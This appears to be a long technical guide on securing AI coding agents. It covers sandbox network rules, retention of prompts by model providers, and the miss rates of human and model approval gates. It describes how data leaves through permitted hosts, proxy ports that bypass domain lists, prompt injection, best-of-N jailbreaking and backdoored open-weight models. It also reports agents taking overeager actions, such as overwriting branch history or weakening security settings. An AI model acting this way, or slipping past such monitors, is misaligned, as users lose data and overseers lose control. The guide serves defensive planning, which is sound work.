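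In some products, the list of permitted destinations does not apply during set-up. Codex's cloud service gives set-up scripts full internet access, then deletes the project's secrets before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a hijacked agent, but not from a malicious library whose installation script runs during set-up. GitHub also exempts set-up steps from the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent, and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

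The table compares these products once the team has turned on their network controls.

| Product | Default access for commands | What a rule can specify | Network access during set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox, local | No hosts until somebody approves them | Hostname and port | No separate set-up phase |
| Claude Code, cloud | Preset list of package sources and other sites | Hostname | Same level as the session |
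| Codex, local | None | Hostname | No separate set-up phase |
| Codex, cloud | None | Hostname and type of request | Full |
| Copilot cloud agent | Preset list of package sources and other sites | Hostname or path | Outside the firewall |

### What traffic inspection adds and costs

A proxy can read encrypted traffic if the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the proxy controls. It decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real site. The team can then write rules about paths, accounts and types of request. For example, it could allow downloads from one project's folder on a package server and block all other requests to that server, as GitHub's path rules do for Copilot. The team can also log what left the sandbox.

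Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its built-in proxy decrypt traffic, but only to hide credentials from commands. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy inserts the key into requests to chosen hosts. If a hijacked command sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker does not get the key. The setting does not filter content, so the command could still send the project's source code to any permitted host.

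Anthropic tells teams to supply their own proxy for filtering, but Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check do not apply to traffic through that proxy. The team has to rebuild whichever of these protections it needs. Claude Code has two proxy ports for different kinds of traffic, and a command can connect to either. Even if the team replaces only one, commands can bypass the built-in domain lists by connecting through the replacement.

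Inspection also breaks some tools. On macOS, Terraform and other programs written in Go may fail their certificate checks inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends that teams with an inspecting proxy use a setting that makes these tools work but weakens network isolation. Credential masking can fail on some Amazon requests because they carry a signature over their contents that the proxy cannot recompute. The inspecting proxy also becomes a sensitive system, because every password and file that passes through it is readable there.

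Inspecting requests only helps if the team can state which ones are legitimate. Anthropic could do this in Cowork because each virtual machine had one valid token. A proxy can't check whether an upload to a public site is legitimate unless someone has listed the accounts the organisation owns, and scanning the content won't help much if the agent encrypted the file first. A team that inspects requests therefore still needs to keep its list of permitted destinations short.

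Copilot adds a warning to the pull request when its firewall blocks a connection, so a reviewer learns about failed attempts. But Anthropic observes that when data leaves through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### The route in each configuration

The allowlisted configuration is most exposed to this risk because commands can read most of the developer's disk and reach sites where strangers have accounts. Refusing unlisted hosts instead of asking for approval only stops the list from growing by accident. The team can reduce the risk most by replacing public package sites with an internal copy, listing storage addresses in full and blocking access to credential files. If the agent needs to push code to github.com, some risk will remain unless a proxy checks the repository.

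A cloud session exposes less data than a local one because it holds only a copy of the repository. How easily that copy can leave depends on the vendor's default network settings, which are stricter in Codex than in Claude Code. Even with Claude Code's network access turned off, data can still leave through GitHub traffic and connectors, which bypass the session's allowlist.

In the self-hosted configuration, commands can reach only internal servers, so an outsider cannot collect the data directly. But a ticket system that emails customers could still send a file outside the company, and a shared wiki could expose it to employees who should not have it. Claude Code lets commands connect to an approved internal hostname, while Codex blocks private addresses by default, even when the hostname is on the approved list. Teams using Codex have to add exceptions, and should name individual addresses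 instead of opening the whole internal network.

The offline configuration closes this route for commands. A sandboxed command could not have carried out the Cowork theft, because it could not have contacted Anthropic's API with any key. Data can still leave if the developer approves running a command outside the sandbox, or if the agent copies a secret into code that someone later publishes. The agent program's own connection to the model provider also stays open.

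## Code and data sent to the model provider

Even in the offline configuration, the agent program sends the context to the model provider at every step. This happens without an attacker or a software fault. The risk depends on what enters the context, how long the provider keeps it and who can read it there.

### From the disk to the provider's log

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, where "prompt" means the whole context. TLS protects the data from eavesdroppers in transit, but the provider decrypts it on arrival because the model needs the plain text.

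Suppose a web application cannot connect to its test database, and a developer asks the agent to find out why. The agent opens the settings file, which holds the database's address, a username and a password. The file's contents enter the model's context without an approval prompt. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of the session on the developer's disk for 30 days by default, so the computer now holds a second copy of the password.

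If an agent reads a password while fixing a bug, the provider receives it with the next request and usually with each one after that, so 40 more steps would send it another 40 times. The model may not need the password to fix the bug, for example if the cause is a misspelled hostname. Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days under its standard commercial terms.

A developer who notices that a password has been sent to the model provider should change it, because the developer can't check whether the provider has deleted its copy. Changing the password makes every copy useless, but leaked source code and customer records can't be invalidated this way.

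Developers can also send a session to Anthropic deliberately. The feedback command in Claude Code transmits the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may also ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the developer agrees, the program removes text that looks like a known type of key or token and uploads the rest, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. This filter may miss an ordinary database password.

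### Which rules keep a file out of the context

No sandbox setting controls this transfer, so the offline and allowlisted configurations send the provider the same kinds of data. A team can control only what enters the context.

Rules against reading a file have to cover both shell commands and the agent's built-in file-reading tool. A team can test its rules by putting a made-up password in a protected file, then asking the agent to read the file both ways.

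Even then, the application has to read its own settings to run. If a failed connection produces an error message that includes the password, the agent program will add the message to the context. Blocking the application from the file would prevent this, but the agent could no longer run the failing test. Roy faced the same conflict with a compiler that included confidential files in its output. Claude Code's credential masking would not help, because most database drivers do not use its proxy. The simplest solution is to keep real passwords out of the project and give the agent a test database with invented data and a password that works nowhere else.

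Read rules offer less protection in the cloud configuration because the vendor's machine holds even the files that the agent never opens. However, a developer can delete a Claude Code cloud session at any time.

### Retention and training terms

The table lists the terms Anthropic published for Claude Code in 2026 and those OpenAI published for its API, which Codex can use.

| Account | Does the provider train models on the data? | How long does the provider normally keep it? |
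|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal plan, training allowed | Yes | Five years |
| Claude Code, personal plan, training refused | No | 30 days |
| Claude Code, Team, Enterprise or API | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days |
| Claude Code with zero data retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not at all, with exceptions |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, and longer for some features |
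| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not at all, with exceptions |

How the provider may use code depends more on the developer's account than on the product. A developer who works on company code through a personal Claude plan with training allowed gives Anthropic the right to keep that code for five years and train on it, even if the employer has negotiated much stricter terms for its own account. Similarly, Codex users can sign in with a ChatGPT account instead of an API key, and the terms of that ChatGPT plan then apply.

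The 30-day figure also has an exception for large customers, who can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these records include transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines, which Anthropic stores for six years by default. An organisation can set a shorter period, and the Compliance API does not capture local sessions covered by zero data retention. A security team that wants these transcripts for its own investigations can therefore expect Anthropic to hold much more of the organisation's source code.

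GitHub Copilot and Cursor offer models from several companies, so both the maker of the agent and the provider of the chosen model may handle the context. A promise from one does not bind the other unless they have agreed on it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* mentions such agreements, under which some products built on Claude may offer their own business customers the option of no storage. A team using such an agent needs to check the terms for each available model, because switching models can change which company receives the code.

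### What zero data retention leaves out

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the provider processes each request, returns the answer and stores neither, apart from stated exceptions. The provider still receives the password in the settings file, but should have no copy of it once the request is complete.

Anthropic grants zero data retention (ZDR) to approved customers, separately for each organisation. It warns that ZDR does not apply when a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account or uses a key from another organisation. Administrators can use managed settings to require logins through the right organisation. Without these settings, ZDR coverage depends on every developer remembering to use the right account.

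Some features of Anthropic's API fall outside zero data retention (ZDR) because they need to store data. These include uploaded files, batches of requests that run later, and code that runs on Anthropic's servers, for which the company keeps data for up to 30 days. The newer versions of the web search and web fetching tools also fall outside ZDR by default because they run code to filter their results. The tools a coding agent uses most, for running shell commands and editing text, run on the customer's machine and are eligible for ZDR.

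When a ZDR customer uses a feature that ZDR excludes, the API generally accepts the request, and the data follows that feature's ordinary retention rules. For customers under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, the API rejects most such requests with an error. In Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR, Anthropic disables features that would need to store prompts or outputs. An organisation that builds its own agent on the API has to check for itself whether ZDR covers the features it uses.

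Other exceptions apply regardless of which features a team uses. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically check for misuse, and can keep data where the law requires it. If the classifiers flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. A false alarm could therefore make a session that should have left no copy one of a commercial customer's longest-kept records at Anthropic. Teams that test software for security flaws have particular reason to plan for this because their legitimate work can look like an attack.

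OpenAI makes similar exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). It keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and several API features store data even for ZDR customers. OpenAI may also keep an encrypted numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model, to avoid processing the same opening text twice. Anthropic holds comparable data in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.

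### The retention rule for Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It calls these Covered Models, its category for models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and would do more harm if misused. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Only approved partners can use the Mythos models, so the rule affects most customers only when they use Fable models.

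Most commercial customers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their data for 30 days, but customers with ZDR could no longer use the strongest model under their existing terms. Claude Code hides or disables the Fable models in its menu if an organisation cannot use them, and Anthropic's server rejects requests for them whatever the settings on the developer's machine.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which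 an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These are reasonable protections against casual access, but a bank or law firm may have a duty not to let any outside company store the material.

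Anthropic's argument shows that someone must keep the data for a while, but that need not be Anthropic. The company accepted this in September, when *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system Anthropic had designed with more than 100 customers. EFS puts prompts and outputs in cloud storage that the customer controls and can encrypt with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search that storage for patterns of misuse and report them to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to Pogorelec, the reports contain neither prompts nor responses.

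EFS entered public beta in November, on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google. Until EFS is widely available, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary ZDR for the Fable models in their own internal applications. By the end of 2026, some customers no longer had to choose between the strongest model and a provider that stores nothing. Customers that qualify for neither arrangement still have to choose, but they can do so separately for each workspace, turning on 30-day storage in one to use Fable for less sensitive projects and keeping ZDR in the others.

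With EFS, the password from the example would be stored in the customer's own cloud account, alongside the source code and command output from every other monitored session. Keeping it there is better if the customer secures the storage well. However, the storage also gives an attacker inside the customer's network another valuable target, and the customer has to pay for it.

Staying with an older model also carries a security risk. In Anthropic's September tests of planted instructions, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded nearly five times as often against Opus 5, which ZDR customers can use, as against Fable 5.1. A team that rejects Fable to avoid 30 days of storage may be accepting a higher risk that a hostile web page takes control of its agent. Avoiding storage may justify that risk for a team that works mostly on its own code, but probably not for an agent that reads public bug reports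 all day.

OpenAI took a different position in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. This system also searches for patterns across requests in storage the customer controls, but OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear, because OpenAI's API terms let it make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers after written notice. OpenAI may then keep those customers' content on its own servers, and its staff may review what its classifiers flag when investigating or trying to prevent severe harm.

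Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw its temporary arrangement. A provider can change its terms for the next model it releases, so an organisation should treat such a change as a reason to reopen its risk acceptance.

### What a contract cannot remove

Both companies' terms allow them to keep data longer when the law requires it. In 2025, for example, the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even though the customers whose conversations they contained were not parties to the case. Such an order can cover only data that the provider has stored, so ZDR protects against this, except for flagged sessions and excluded features.

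Providers also depend on other companies. Claude Code sends error reports from the developer's machine to Sentry, an outside monitoring service, unless the team turns this off. For customers who choose American or European processing, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt incoming requests within the region, so these customers must also trust Cloudflare. Services that the agent connects to have their own retention rules and are not covered by Anthropic's or OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

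Some organisations buy the model through a cloud provider that already hosts their data, so that fewer companies handle it. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider handles the data instead of Anthropic. When a team uses Fable on those services, Amazon or Google keeps the 30 days of stored prompts. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic remains responsible for processing the data, so the logs can be held by Anthropic.

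A provider can follow its contract and still suffer an intrusion. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. These were sales, human resources and IT systems, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The researchers reached material including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages from Slack, the company's chat system, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reported that the intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

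Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had gained limited access, but said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its flaw-reporting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

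The incident is evidence that outsiders can quickly enter a leading AI company's office systems through software the company did not write. It is much weaker evidence about the systems that store prompts, which Anthropic keeps under tighter control and which Cathedral apparently did not reach. But a customer cannot independently measure how well that separation would hold against an attacker who wanted the prompts and had months to get them. The customer can only reduce what such an attacker would find, by keeping secrets out of the context and agreeing to the shortest retention period available.

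### Running the model in-house

The self-hosted configuration removes the model provider, and with it the provider's retention terms, staff, subcontractors and breaches. It may be the only one of the four configurations that an organisation can use if it is not allowed to send its code to an outside company.

The agent program may still connect to its maker's servers. Before Claude Code's built-in tool fetches a web page, it sends the page's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a list of unsafe sites, whichever company supplies the model. An internal server's hostname can reveal sensitive information, such as the name of an unannounced product. If the network blocks Anthropic's address, the tool stops working until an administrator turns the check off. Separate settings control usage metrics, error reports and surveys. An organisation should therefore block outgoing traffic from both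 the machine that runs the agent program and the commands the program starts, then check which functions fail.

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so a self-hosting team has to use a model whose developer has published them or licensed them for private use. Such models are usually weaker than the best hosted ones. They make more mistakes in the code they write and may be easier for an attacker to mislead, as the earlier comparison of injection rates suggests. A team that self-hosts to prevent its code from leaking could end up with more flaws in that code, which is not worthwhile if the code was not very sensitive.

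The organisation also becomes responsible for its own logs. The model server and any gateway in front of it may record every prompt, and the organisation's normal backups may copy those records. In the example, the database password could stay in the server's log for years if nobody has set a deletion period. Colleagues who administer the server could read it even if they aren't authorised to use the database. A court can also order the organisation to hand over the logs. A self-hosting team therefore needs the rules it would have demanded from a provider, such as a fixed retention period, a short list of people with access and a record of each time they use it.

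An organisation that downloads a model's weights still cannot be sure what the publisher trained the model to do. An administrator can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the publisher provides, but this confirms only that nobody altered the file on the way. A developer could train a model to write secure code in general but insert a weakness when a certain phrase appears in the project, and ordinary testing would be unlikely to include that phrase. Hosted models carry this risk too, but their customers have a contract with a known company, whereas anyone can upload a modified copy of a popular open model. Network limits give partial protection, because a model trained to steal code would have no direct way to send it outside the organisation, but the model could still put a flaw in the code it writes.

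## What approval gates miss

An approval gate can stop a dangerous command whether it came from an attacker's instructions or the agent's own mistake. But human reviewers and reviewing models both let many dangerous actions through, partly because they don't get all the information they need.

### What the approver can see

A person usually sees the command the agent wants to run and has to work out what it will do. Suppose a developer asks for a clean rebuild and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This deletes old build files in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's history in another where the Makefile defines "clean" differently. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Shall We Approve?* to show that nobody can judge such a command from its text alone.

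*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Approval dialogs have also sometimes misdescribed the action, so even careful readers approved something other than what was described.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from arguing for its own request and keeps text planted in files or web pages away from the classifier. However, the classifier also lacks facts that appear only in tool output. If the agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to check whose job it is. Anthropic has since given it a few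 facts about the environment, such as whether an upload's destination is a public repository.

Codex's automatic reviewer gets more evidence than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives a shortened transcript that includes tool outputs, and it can also run read-only checks, although it rarely does. But some tool outputs may contain an attacker's text, so Anthropic's design deliberately leaves them out.

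Claude Code and Codex also differ in who approves actions by default. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless somebody turns on the automatic reviewer.

### Why a 93% approval rate is not an error rate

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it later reported 97%. It attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

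A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a developer rejects 70. The approval rate is 93% whether those 70 include all five dangerous requests or none. Codex's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI does not take this as a sign of carelessness.

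Measuring misses requires prompts already known to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of this kind. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and this drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the overall approval rate.

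Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

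People did better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but they still approved many actions they had not requested. The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. The prompts may have helped, because they described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. The actions were also milder than a destructive shell command, and some participants may have welcomed them.

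Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files of secrets. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads permission prompts carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

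### How more prompts can weaken protection

Asking for approval more often in response to these results may not help, because people who get too many prompts find ways to avoid them. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had similar rules for Python.

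Of the 105 incident reports involving user review in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 concerned actions that ran with automatic approval. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a user clicks "don't ask again" out of fatigue, that approval becomes a permanent rule.

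Experienced users also rely less on approval prompts. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, they approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it comes too late when a single command deletes a database.

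A sandbox like Anthropic's, which cut prompts by 84%, reduces this pressure, but that figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer model review as the only alternative to constant prompts. That model's miss rate therefore matters to anyone who wants fewer interruptions.

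### What the reviewing models miss

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI in April 2026. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

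OpenAI separately tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injection cases in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the prompt injection rate to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. That may be right, but a team worried about deletion should use the lower figure.

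Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions. Employees had denied these actions at the time, or somebody had flagged them afterwards. Auto mode's classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

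On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It has two stages. The first is quick and blocks readily, and on its own would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones. The second reviews only the actions the first blocked. It allows most of the harmless ones but also some overeager ones, which raises the miss rate to 17%.

An outside test found far higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a system that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions. The classifier never received 51 of those 115 because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can inspect them through version control. But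 in the test, some project files controlled stored data, and agents edited them directly when the usual command was missing.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
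| Claude Code auto mode | Overeager actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | Unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Not published | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic injection cases in three categories | Not published | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

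The miss rates of 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's auto mode don't show that OpenAI's is better, because auto mode's rate ranges from 5.7% to 81% depending on the test. OpenAI generated its overeager cases, while Anthropic collected real ones, which may be harder to recognise. Each company also decided for itself which actions counted as dangerous.

A fair ranking would also need comparable rates of false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous request by blocking all requests. OpenAI found that its reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had already approved. If some of those users clicked without reading, the reviewer scores higher on this measure when it repeats their mistakes.

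Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack agents with planted text, and none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the gate stops attacks, because only 0.09% of attacks, or fewer than one in 720, succeeded without it. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the rule

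In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three products on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues had used. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the forbidden actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. Although the tasks were the same, these rates do not rank the reviewers, because each judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of permitted actions, compared with 10% for Codex's. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

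The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted. Stronger models did not reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rates for the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and false alarms fell too. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, the agents proposed no forbidden actions.

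A team would probably gain less than these results suggest, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a real team would have to think of the rules itself. Still, writing "delete only my own files in the test environment" takes little effort, and it also helps a human approver.

The Makefile problem needs a different remedy, because the approver can't see what effects the command will have. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a container without network access and records what happens. A reviewing model then reads a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

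The researchers tested this on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a project's own tools. With Caper running inside Claude Code, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% for auto mode's rules and classifier, which ran on an OpenAI model here. Caper blocked 2% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools. However, the tests didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and could write a tool that detects the container and delays its harmful behaviour.

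### How many dangerous requests pass two gates

In the tester study, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's model missed 11.0% of the same commands. At those rates, if a team's agents made 100 dangerous requests a month, about 86 would get past a person alone and 11 would get past the model alone.

If both must approve, it is tempting to multiply the miss rates: 100 × 0.110 × 0.864 = 9.5 requests. The correct formula is

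share passing both gates = *m*₁ × *m*₂|₁,

where *m*₂|₁ is the second gate's miss rate on the requests that the first gate has already missed. It equals the second gate's ordinary miss rate only if the errors are independent. The counts that Anthropic published make it possible to check:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
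| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the two gates' errors were independent, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have passed both, but 110 did (10.4%). Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. For the team, the person therefore stops about 0.6 of the 11 requests that pass the model, instead of the 1.5 expected if errors were independent.

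Multiplying the gates' miss rates can produce a much larger error when both gates are good. Suppose two reviewing models each miss 10 of the 100 requests. Multiplication predicts that one request will pass both. But if eight of the ten break a rule that neither model was told, both will miss those eight. Yang and colleagues found that untold rules were the usual cause of misses in their tests, so a second model with the same information may add little. A second gate is more useful if it gets different evidence, such as a record of the command's effects.

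Multiplication also assumes that either gate can stop the action. In many workflows, the model instead refers suspicious requests to a person, who can allow them. A dangerous request then passes if the model misses it, or if the model flags it and the person approves it anyway:

share passing = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂|flagged.

Here *m*₂|flagged is the person's miss rate on requests that the model has flagged. In the tester study, this arrangement would have let through the 116 commands that auto mode allowed and the 800 that it blocked but the testers approved. Together these make up 87 of every 100 commands, compared with about 10 when both the model and the person must approve. The testers saw no warning from the model, and a warning would probably have made them more careful. But in one version of Yan's experiment, a model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants for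 a decision, and they still approved 46% of them.

A team should check who can overrule a block. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to take one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

### Gates in the four configurations

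In the offline configuration, few commands should need to leave the sandbox, so a person is more likely to read each request. But one mistaken approval removes the file and network limits for that command. Vendors disagree about who is responsible for the result.

The allowlisted configuration produces more approval requests because agents keep needing new hosts. The team can avoid reviewer fatigue by replacing the gate with a fixed rule that refuses every unlisted host. Developers will then have to ask an administrator for each new host, and some may switch to a less restricted tool if the answer takes days.

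None of these miss rates bear on the reference cloud configuration, which has no gate for individual commands.

In the self-hosted configuration, any reviewing model must also run on the organisation's own servers, and the miss rates for Claude Code and Codex don't apply to it. If the organisation uses the same model as agent and reviewer, both may overlook the same dangers. The organisation can measure the reviewer's miss rate by planting known dangerous requests, as in the tester study, and counting how many the reviewer approves.

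## Gaps and faults in the sandbox itself

A wrongly approved command does less harm if it still runs inside a working sandbox. But some parts of a coding agent run outside the sandbox by design, a team's settings may loosen it or leave it off, and the sandbox's own code may contain defects. A team can contain the parts that run outside by putting a wider boundary around the agent, and an administrator can correct the settings. Usually only the vendor can repair a defect, and the team carries the risk until it installs the update.

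### What the sandbox does not cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands and the processes they start. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the most common mistake is to assume that it restricts everything Claude does. In May 2026, Anthropic's manual listed two things the sandbox does not restrict: the built-in file tools and computer use, in which Claude controls the screen of the developer's real desktop. It now also lists web tools, local connectors, hooks (scripts that the agent program runs automatically at fixed points) and mods (plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code). Hooks and connectors existed before May, so the longer list partly reflects better documentation.

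Some gaps are new. On 9 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that mods the agent writes turn on without asking in auto mode, even if administrators have locked the sandbox's domains or forbidden unsandboxed commands. Any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox. A mod's own tool calls no longer raise permission prompts, although deny rules and organisation policy still apply. A team that assessed the sandbox in October would have different gaps after a routine update.

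GitHub's firewall for the Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It exempts connectors and set-up steps, so a connector can reach a host that the firewall would block for a shell command. Roy quotes similar limits on features meant to hide files from the agent. GitHub's content exclusion does not work in Copilot's command-line agent or in its agent mode for code editors, and Cursor's ignore file cannot stop the terminal or connectors from reading the files it lists.

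Roy also classified fifteen ways that a protected file could reach the model in one deployment. The permission rules and the sandbox each covered two of these. The sandbox alone covered another seven, in which a command reads the file without matching the deny list. The permission rules alone covered one, the built-in reading tool. Neither covered the other five, which were a connector, a hook, a build step, the compiler and the project's version history. Roy tried only two of the fifteen and worked out the rest from documentation and reasoning, so the count shows where rules apply, not how often an attack would succeed.

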